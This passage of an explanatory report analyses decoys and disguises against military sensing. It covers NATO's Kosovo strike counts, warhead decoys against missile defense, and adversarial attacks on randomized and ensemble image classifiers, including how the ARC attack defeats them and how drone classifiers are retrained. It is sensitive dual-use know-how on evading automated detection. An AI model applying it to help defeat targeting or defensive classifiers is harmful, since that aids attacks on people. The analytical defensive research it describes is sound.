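|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

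The gap is partly due to counting different things. According to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), NATO's 93 included both destroyed and damaged vehicles, and NATO had physical evidence that 26 of them were destroyed: 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek's 14 probably refers to those tanks.

The best evidence on the decoys is NATO's own breakdown, reported by The Independent. Pilots reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. NATO's investigators confirmed 26 on the ground and another 67 from other sources, such as cockpit video. They classed 19 as duplicates and 9 as decoys, and couldn't confirm the other 60. Leaving out the duplicates, at least 9 of 162 strikes, or 6%, hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. That is an upper limit only if every strike NATO validated hit a real vehicle.

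Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes of all kinds, or about 2%. This is a poor estimate of how often decoys fooled pilots, because NATO dropped about half of the pilots' reports for lack of a second source and a destroyed decoy leaves little to find.

NATO said that the Yugoslav army had cleared away the missing wrecks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says the army used about a hundred heavy transporters to do it. *Disjointed War*, a RAND study of the campaign, says that the army had few such vehicles and that investigators found no drag marks. It also reports that Yugoslavia's declared stock of main battle tanks fell only from 1,025 to 1,016 over the year, though nobody can verify these figures. A letter in Air & Space Forces Magazine claims that NATO's team first made a case for only 77 tank hits, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 repeat strikes as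 separate hits.

A former Air Force consultant on the campaign wrote *True Blue*, and Haun was one of the pilots who presented NATO's revised count, so both had some stake in it. Haun still provides a useful check, because in 2010 he returned to six places he had bombed. Witnesses confirmed his reports where he had seen the target himself, but not at the one place where he had inferred it from other signs, such as tracks leading to a barn. Unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the army had put many of its decoys, so his visits provide little evidence about them.

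Haun also argues that counts of destroyed tanks are a poor measure of success, because airstrikes that frighten an army into hiding its tanks leave fewer to hit. Hiding tanks also lowers the prevalence of real targets among the objects a classifier sees. An army that hides its real vehicles and leaves its decoys in the open can make most of the visible targets false.

### Warheads among balloons

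Missile defense has the longest public record of research on decoys. An intercontinental ballistic missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, where the warhead coasts for 20 to 30 minutes. There is almost no air there to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as the warhead. Engineers use the term "discrimination" for telling the warhead apart from decoys. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which considers North Korean attacks on the United States, treats discrimination as the main unsolved problem of intercepting warheads in space.

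An attacker can make decoys look like the warhead, for example by using metal-coated plastic balloons that imitate its appearance to radar and infrared sensors. It can also make the warhead look like a decoy by enclosing it in one of these balloons, a technique called anti-simulation. This is easier because a balloon is simpler to copy than a warhead. The American Physical Society adds that an attacker might have to flight-test lookalike decoys but could test balloons around warheads unseen on the ground.

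Bayes' rule explains why anti-simulation is effective. If a warhead and a decoy produce the same readings, the detection rate and the rate of accepting decoys are equal at any threshold. Their ratio is then 1, so an alarm leaves the odds unchanged. With a warhead in one of ten identical balloons, the probability that each balloon holds it stays at 10%. Adding a sensor helps only if it measures something that differs between the balloons, such as how they move when disturbed, since the warhead makes its balloon heavier.

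The US system for intercepting these warheads, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which cost about $70 million each. The American Physical Society says the defender would fire four or five at every object it couldn't rule out as a warhead, costing $280 million to $350 million per object. At that rate, 8 to 11 objects would use up the interceptors.

The interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests. The table uses that 55% rate as each interceptor's chance of success, with independent failures and all 44 interceptors spread evenly over the objects, only one of which is the warhead.

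| Objects the defender can't tell apart | Interceptors per object | Chance of hitting the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 96% |
| 22 | 2 | 80% |
| 44 | 1 | 55% |
| 88 | 1 for every second object | 28% |

If ten missiles each released a warhead and one balloon, the defense would face 20 objects. With two interceptors for each object, the chance of stopping all ten warheads would be about 10%, and a single nuclear warhead that got through could destroy much of a city.

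Even these figures are probably optimistic. As the American Physical Society points out, firing more interceptors doesn't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or a shared mistake about which object is the warhead. The tests also favored the defender. When they included decoys, the decoys were much brighter or much dimmer than the target, and engineers had programmed the interceptor in advance to use that difference. An attacker would choose decoys that don't differ from the warhead in this way.

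The defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result and firing again only if the first missed the warhead. That requires sensors that can distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed balloon, and the American Physical Society doubts that the present ones can. A planned new interceptor will carry several kill vehicles, the parts that collide with the target. This will let it attack more objects but will not help identify the warhead.

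The Missile Defense Agency, which runs the system, disputed the 2022 edition of the study, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's testing office has concluded that the system can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The American Physical Society accepts that the system may have some capability against such threats, but disagrees about what kind of attack to expect.

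It is hard to tell from public evidence whether North Korea has built effective decoys. Its countermeasures are secret, and CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that comprehensive histories of such devices are rare because of classification. The American Physical Society relies on well-understood physics, North Korea's demonstrated ability to break up a rocket stage on purpose, and a 1999 US intelligence judgment that new missile powers would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. This is good evidence that North Korea could build effective decoys, but not that it has built them.

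## Randomized, ensembled and diversified classifiers

An adversary who has studied a classifier can prepare disguises and decoys for it, as long as the classifier stays the same. The defender can reduce this advantage by using several classifiers and making it hard to predict which one will examine a given vehicle. In the earlier invented example, choosing at random between a visible-light and an infrared camera cut the worst-case miss rate from 60% to 35.8%. Those cameras fail on different disguises, but two neural networks that work on the same kind of image often fail on the same ones. Some published defenses offered no protection once researchers attacked them properly.

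### Why unpredictability can help

Meunier and colleagues illustrate the benefit with points on a line. In a military version of their example, half of the objects are trucks, all at position 0, and the rest are launchers, half of them at −1 and half at 1. The adversary may move any object by up to 1. Classifier L raises an alarm on anything left of −0.5, and classifier R on anything right of 0.5.

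Without an adversary, each classifier misses the launchers at the far end and gets everything else right, so its error rate is 25%. With an adversary, L is wrong about every object. Launchers at −1 move to 0, where L raises no alarm, and trucks move to −1, where L raises a false alarm. L already missed the launchers at 1. R fails in the same way with −1 and 1 swapped, so both classifiers have an adversarial risk of 100%.

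Now suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between L and R for each object. A truck can move left to fool L or right to fool R, but it can't do both, so truck attacks succeed half the time. Launchers still escape by moving to 0. The risk is therefore 25% from the trucks plus 50% from the launchers, or 75%.

If the adversary always moved its trucks right, the defender could use L every time and cut the risk to 50%. An adversary that has to commit first should therefore randomize too, sending each truck left or right with equal probability. Neither side can then gain by changing its strategy.

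The example considers only two fixed classifiers, L and R. A classifier that never raised an alarm would misclassify only the launchers, so its risk would be 50%, lower than that of the coin toss. It would be useless in practice, but its lower risk shows that the gain from randomizing depends on which fixed classifiers the defender could have used instead.

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved a more general result for two-class problems. Their adversary knows the classifier and can move each input up to a fixed distance. It incurs a small penalty for the share of inputs it changes or for the average distance it moves them, so it leaves alone any input it can't push across the decision boundary. Under these conditions, no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other, so retraining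 against the current best attack always leaves a different attack that works better.

They also proved that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of two classifiers performs better. The best attack on the fixed classifier pushes nearby inputs across its boundary in both directions, so many inputs in a narrow strip along the boundary end up on the wrong side. The second classifier reverses the answers within that strip. An attack designed for one classifier then tends to fail on the other, so it usually succeeds only when the classifier it targets is drawn.

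The proof assumes that the adversary doesn't randomize, and it doesn't show how large the gain is. In Pinot and colleagues' illustration, adversarial training cuts the number of successful attacks from 8 to 7, and the mixture cuts it to 6.5. Meunier and colleagues let the adversary randomize and dropped the penalty. They showed that the best mixture is never worse than the best fixed classifier, but not that it is always better.

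*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee a randomized classifier will outperform the best fixed one when people alter their own data to get a favorable decision. The best fixed classifier must still make errors, and at least two equally good classifiers must provoke best responses that don't overlap.

### Three ways to use several models

A defender with several models can average their scores, draw one at random for each input, or field different models on different units or dates.

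| Design | What the adversary must learn | What a captured unit reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores of all models | One change that fools the combined result | Everything |
| Draw one model for each input | The models and their probabilities | All the models, but not future draws |
| Field different models on different units or dates | Which model a particular unit carries | One model |

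Averaging the outputs of five networks in effect creates one larger network with no randomness, and an attack program can follow its gradient. This combined network may still be harder to fool, but all five networks have to run on every image. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, put the extra computing for leading methods at four to five times that of a single model. A single larger network trained on attacked images could match those methods with the same computing.

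A drone that draws its model at random runs only one at a time, which suits a small computer, but it has to store all of them. The draw must also be unpredictable. If an adversary recovers a drone and finds that its random number generator restarts from the same value on every flight, the adversary can work out the draws in advance.

Fielding different models on different drones reveals the least per capture, because a captured drone exposes only the model it carries. But if five models are equally common, an adversary can collect all five after capturing about 11 drones on average. It may not need all five, since a disguise computed against one model can work on the others.

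### When a second model helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out exactly when choosing randomly between two models helps. For some inputs, a single allowed change fools both models, so randomizing achieves nothing. For others, the adversary can fool only one of the models, or neither. Randomizing helps with the remaining inputs, where the adversary can fool either model but needs a different change for each, so it has to guess which model will be used.

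Let s be the share of inputs of this last kind, and let a₁ and a₂ be the adversarial risks of the two models. A fair coin toss gives

risk = (a₁ + a₂ − s) / 2

This is lower than the risk of either model alone only if s is greater than the difference between a₁ and a₂.

| Risk of model 1 | Risk of model 2 | s | Risk of a coin toss | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | Coin toss |
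| 50% | 50% | 5% | 47.5% | Coin toss |
| 40% | 60% | 30% | 35% | Coin toss |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 45% | Model 1 alone |

The risk can never fall below half that of the more vulnerable model unless the other model alone is already that good. Dbouk and Shanbhag also proved that the defender needs to consider only choosing between the two models with equal probability or using one model alone. The camera example had unequal probabilities because the adversary there chose from a few disguises that each worked part of the time. Here the adversary tailors a change to each image, and the change either fools a model or doesn't.

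If the two models are vulnerable on entirely different images, s is zero and choosing between them by coin toss only averages their risks. A majority vote among three such models would be right every time, because at most one would be wrong on any image. Voting therefore helps when models are vulnerable on different images, and random selection helps when they are vulnerable on the same images but to different changes.

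*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a bound for majority votes. If an attack fools each model independently, with a chance below 50%, the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially as the number of models grows. With a 30% chance per model, a vote of three is wrong 21.6% of the time and a vote of eleven 7.8%. With a 60% chance per model, a vote of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, more often than one model. If the models all fail together, the vote is wrong as often as any one of them.

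Independence is a doubtful assumption when an adversary looks for changes that fool most of the models at once. Attacks on one model also tend to work on others. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) cites an experiment on text classifiers in which changes computed against one network fooled it every time and fooled two networks of other designs 84.9% and 90.2% of the time. If an adversary could fool each of two models on every input, and one change fooled both on 84.9% of inputs, then s, the share of inputs on which no single change fools both, would be at most 15.1%. Choosing between the models by coin toss would then leave a risk of at least 92%.

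### An attack that defeated random ensembles

Pinot and colleagues tested a random mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10, against attacks that changed each color value by up to 8/255. They trained the first network on attacked images and the second on images that fooled the first, then used the second 20% of the time. Under attack, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. On unaltered images, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 83% for the single network.

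The attack in that test averaged the two networks' losses and followed the gradient of the average. This can miss easy errors. Suppose an image lies 0.8 from the flat boundary of each of two models, the two boundaries are at right angles, and the adversary may move the image by 1. Moving the image straight toward one boundary takes it across and fools the system half the time. Moving it in the average direction brings it only 0.71 closer to each boundary, so it fools neither model.

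Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, built an attack called ARC that avoids this. ARC goes through the models one at a time, starting with the one the defender uses most. For each model, it finds the smallest change to the input that crosses that model's decision boundary, combines it with the changes found so far, and scales the result to fit the limit. It keeps the new change unless that would make the ensemble more accurate. If the models are linear and all classify an image correctly, ARC provably finds a change that causes an error whenever one exists within the limit.

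They tested ARC on mixtures built with Pinot and colleagues' method. The perturbation limit was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Images | Single network trained on attacked images | Mixture, averaged-gradient attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
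| CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The mixture looked about 11 to 15 points better than the single network but was 2 to 5 points worse. The condition on s explains the failure. The second network had no resistance to attacks aimed at it, so the gap between the two risks was large. The defender used the robust network about 90% of the time, and 90% of its 45.7% score is 41.1%, close to the score of the whole mixture, so the second network contributed almost nothing under attack.

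Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to differ from one another. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the images had been altered to fool one of the other two, which suggests that attacks hardly transferred. If every alteration fooled only one network, choosing a network at random would give an accuracy of at least about 67%. Under ARC the accuracy was 14.9%, so the average alteration fooled about 2.6 of the three networks. Measuring how well an attack on one model transfers to another therefore understates what an adversary can do by attacking all of them together.

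Randomized defenses had failed like this before. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged each image by a random amount, up to about 10%, and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger blank frame. Combined with adversarial training, this defense came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. They had dismissed an attack on many of the roughly 12,500 combinations of size and position at once as computationally impossible. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defense by optimizing the attack over the whole range of combinations, the same method used to make a painted pattern work from many angles.

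That history weakens one of RAND's recommendations. Zhang and colleagues suggest running separate models on images at several scales, because a patch is extremely unlikely to fool all of them. This is probably true of a patch computed at one scale, but much less certain for one computed against every scale at once, although such a patch would also have to work when printed and seen from a distance.

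Random ensembles are hard to test thoroughly. According to *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), an attack on the average of several models can be arbitrarily ineffective, and finding the best attack is NP-hard when there are many models. A certificate doesn't depend on searching for attacks. *CEAR* (2026) trains several networks so that attacks transfer less between them, then extends randomized smoothing to the whole group to certify how much each image can be altered without changing the group's prediction.

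Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper also offers a better way to build a random ensemble. On benchmark images, ensembles built this way matched the robustness of strong single networks and averaged ensembles with a fraction of the computing. For a drone, the main benefit of a well-built random ensemble may therefore be speed.

### Who benefits from trying again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe a weakness that fixed classifiers don't have. An attacker can submit the same input again and wait for a favorable draw. They call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

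chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

A fixed classifier that is wrong on 5% of inputs gives the same answer every time, so repeating an input gains nothing.

Lucas and colleagues compared two versions of randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. The usual version draws fresh noise for each vote, while the other always reuses the same noise. As the number of attack attempts grew, the usual version became less accurate than the fixed one, even with 100 copies per vote.

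Lucas and colleagues also ran gradient attacks on fixed versions of three random defenses. Two were about as robust as the originals. The third, which adds noise to an image and uses another network to remove it, scored 88% with fresh noise, 67% with the same noise every time, and 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns. Three patterns did as well as fresh noise. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise. But the 21-point drop from fixing the noise is large. The changing noise may give real protection or merely disrupt the attack program, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

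*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) supports the case for fixed classifiers by proving that a defender can draw the random numbers once, in advance, and take a majority vote over the resulting predictions. With enough draws, the vote errs only where the random classifier would err at least half the time, so its worst-case risk is at most about twice as high. That factor of two can matter because it is the most a defender can gain by choosing randomly between two models.

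Drawing a new model at random for each input helps whichever side needs only one success. Suppose a launcher's disguise always defeats one of two models and never the other, and the defender picks between them with equal probability for each drone pass. The launcher stays hidden through five passes with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. If every drone carried the model that the disguise defeats, the launcher would always stay hidden. With random draws, a crew that needs only one undetected pass in which to fire has about a 97% chance of getting one in five passes.

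The adversary must also be able to tolerate the failures. Suppose a truck has a 5% chance of getting past a drone and the drone destroys it otherwise. An adversary that sends up to 14 trucks one at a time, stopping when one gets through, has about an even chance of success and loses about ten trucks on average. Repeating an attempt makes sense when little is lost in each failure, as with a decoy meant to set off a false alarm. The adversary also loses little by testing on a captured drone, but the classifier makes a new random draw in the field, so an input that succeeded in a test may fail there.

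Randomness can also slow an adversary who is searching for an input that fools the classifier. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) trains many small models, each on a different subset of the input's features, and uses a random subset of the models for each query. The paper reports that an attacker then needs more queries, but it tests the method only on synthetic data. The method also chooses features partly by how well accuracy survives random noise, which is a weak guide to how well it survives deliberate attacks.

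An attacker can also counter the randomness by repeating each query and taking the most common answer. If the system gives its usual answer 90% of the time, three repeats identify it 97% of the time, so the attack needs about three times as many queries.

### RAND's shelved models and shuffled pixels

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to limit the damage from a stolen model. The defender splits its training data into several parts, trains a model on each part, and fields one of them. If it learns that an adversary has stolen the fielded model, it replaces that model with one of the others. The adversary still has full knowledge of the old model but can use it only as a surrogate for the new one.

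Smaller training sets make weaker models. In the test on CIFAR-10, a model trained on all the data scored 18% against an adversary who knew neither its data nor its design. Three models, each trained on a third of the data, scored 10–12% against the same attack, where guessing would score 10%.

The value of the shelf depends on how likely theft is. In RAND's tests, the full model scored 18% if its secrets were safe and 8% if the adversary had them all. If q is the probability of theft, its average score is 18 − 10q. The smaller models score about 11%, so even if the defender replaces a stolen model at once, the shelf does better only if q is above about 70%. None of these scores would be acceptable in service. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude that the method may be advisable only when a white-box attack is very likely.

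Training every model on all the data leaves the models with shared weaknesses. In RAND's tests, an adversary with the same data and design as the defender, but without the real model's parameters, cut accuracy to 10%, so replacing a stolen model with a sibling would recover only about two percentage points. Splitting the data among the models would reduce the weaknesses they share but make each model weaker. Collecting different data for each model would avoid this tradeoff, but data on enemy vehicles is scarce.

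RAND's other test used a single model and rearranged the pixels of every image in a secret order before the network processed them. Attacks became much less effective regardless of how much the adversary knew about the model, but accuracy on unaltered images fell by 20%. RAND doesn't specify whether this means 20 points, from 73% to 53%, or a fifth of the original score, which would leave about 58%. Accuracy fell because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, detect patterns among neighboring pixels, which shuffling separates.

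The protection lasts only while the shuffling order stays secret. Every drone has to carry the order, so an adversary who extracts it from a captured drone can include the shuffling in its attack program. Using a different order for each drone would limit the damage, but the defender would have to train a separate network for each drone.

### Several sensors and one vote

Sensors that measure different things are a better source of diversity than networks trained on similar images. Zhang and colleagues note that a printed patch wouldn't fool a radar or a system that intercepts radio signals. They consider combining sensors a strong defense, but how well it works depends on the rule for combining their outputs.

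The table uses invented numbers for three sensors. Each sensor misses 10% of undisguised targets and raises a false alarm on 1% of other objects, and the sensors' errors are independent. A disguise that defeats a sensor makes it miss every time.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Misses, no disguise | Misses, one sensor defeated | Misses, two sensors defeated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
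| At least two of three | 2.8% | 19% | 100% | 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.0001% |

A majority vote among three sensors fails to detect a vehicle if the adversary defeats two of them. If one sensor intercepts radio signals, a crew can defeat it by staying off the radio, and a disguise that fools the camera is then enough to hide the vehicle. An alarm triggered by any one sensor is much harder to suppress, but a decoy then has to fool only one sensor. To choose the best rule, the defender has to estimate whether the adversary will mostly hide its vehicles or mostly put out decoys.

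Zhang and colleagues use a fatal accident to illustrate the risk of several sensors failing together. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a radar, a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The camera didn't detect her until two seconds before the collision. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each change erased its record of her movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

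According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software seems to have trusted whichever sensor reported a detection at each moment rather than taking a vote, so the accident is weak evidence about voting. It does show that one unusual scene can confuse several sensors even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

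Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. A military system could do the same for an object whose label switches between tank, truck and nothing of interest. It could also treat disagreement between sensors as a warning, and have a person look when the radar returns a strong echo where the camera classifier finds nothing. These checks take analysts' time, and an adversary can create disagreements with decoys that fool only one sensor.

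A system can instead learn how much weight to give each model or sensor. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* points out that the part that assigns the weights can also be vulnerable, and may give the most weight to the least robust model.

### Retraining after a new disguise

When a disguise defeats the fielded classifier, the defender can add images of it to the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that updating a model against one specific, known attack is often trivial, and in their simulation, retraining on images with corner reflectors restored almost all of the detector's lost mAP. Retraining doesn't end the contest, because by Pinot and colleagues' theorem, a different attack will work best against the retrained model. The striped Russian trucks of 2026 may be going through such a cycle of disguise and retraining.

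The average miss rate over a cycle depends on how quickly the adversary adopts new disguises and how quickly the defender retrains. For example, a new disguise might raise the miss rate from 2% to 60% until retraining brings it back to 2%.

| Adversary introduces a new disguise every | Defender notices and retrains in | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 15 days | 12% |
| 90 days | 30 days | 21% |
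| 30 days | 30 days | 60% |

The average miss rate over a year doesn't show when the misses happen. An adversary who can choose when to introduce a disguise will save it for an offensive, when the miss rate will be 60%. Images of old disguises also have to stay in the training data when the classifier is retrained, or a pattern that stopped working may work again.

Putting different models on different drones can help the defender notice a new disguise sooner. If every drone runs the same model, a disguise that fools it triggers no alarms. If a fifth of the drones run a model that still detects the disguised vehicles, their alarms will show which vehicles the other drones missed in the same area. The defender can then use those images to retrain the models that failed. This works only if the models differ enough that the disguise doesn't fool all of them, and if the drones can send their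 images back.
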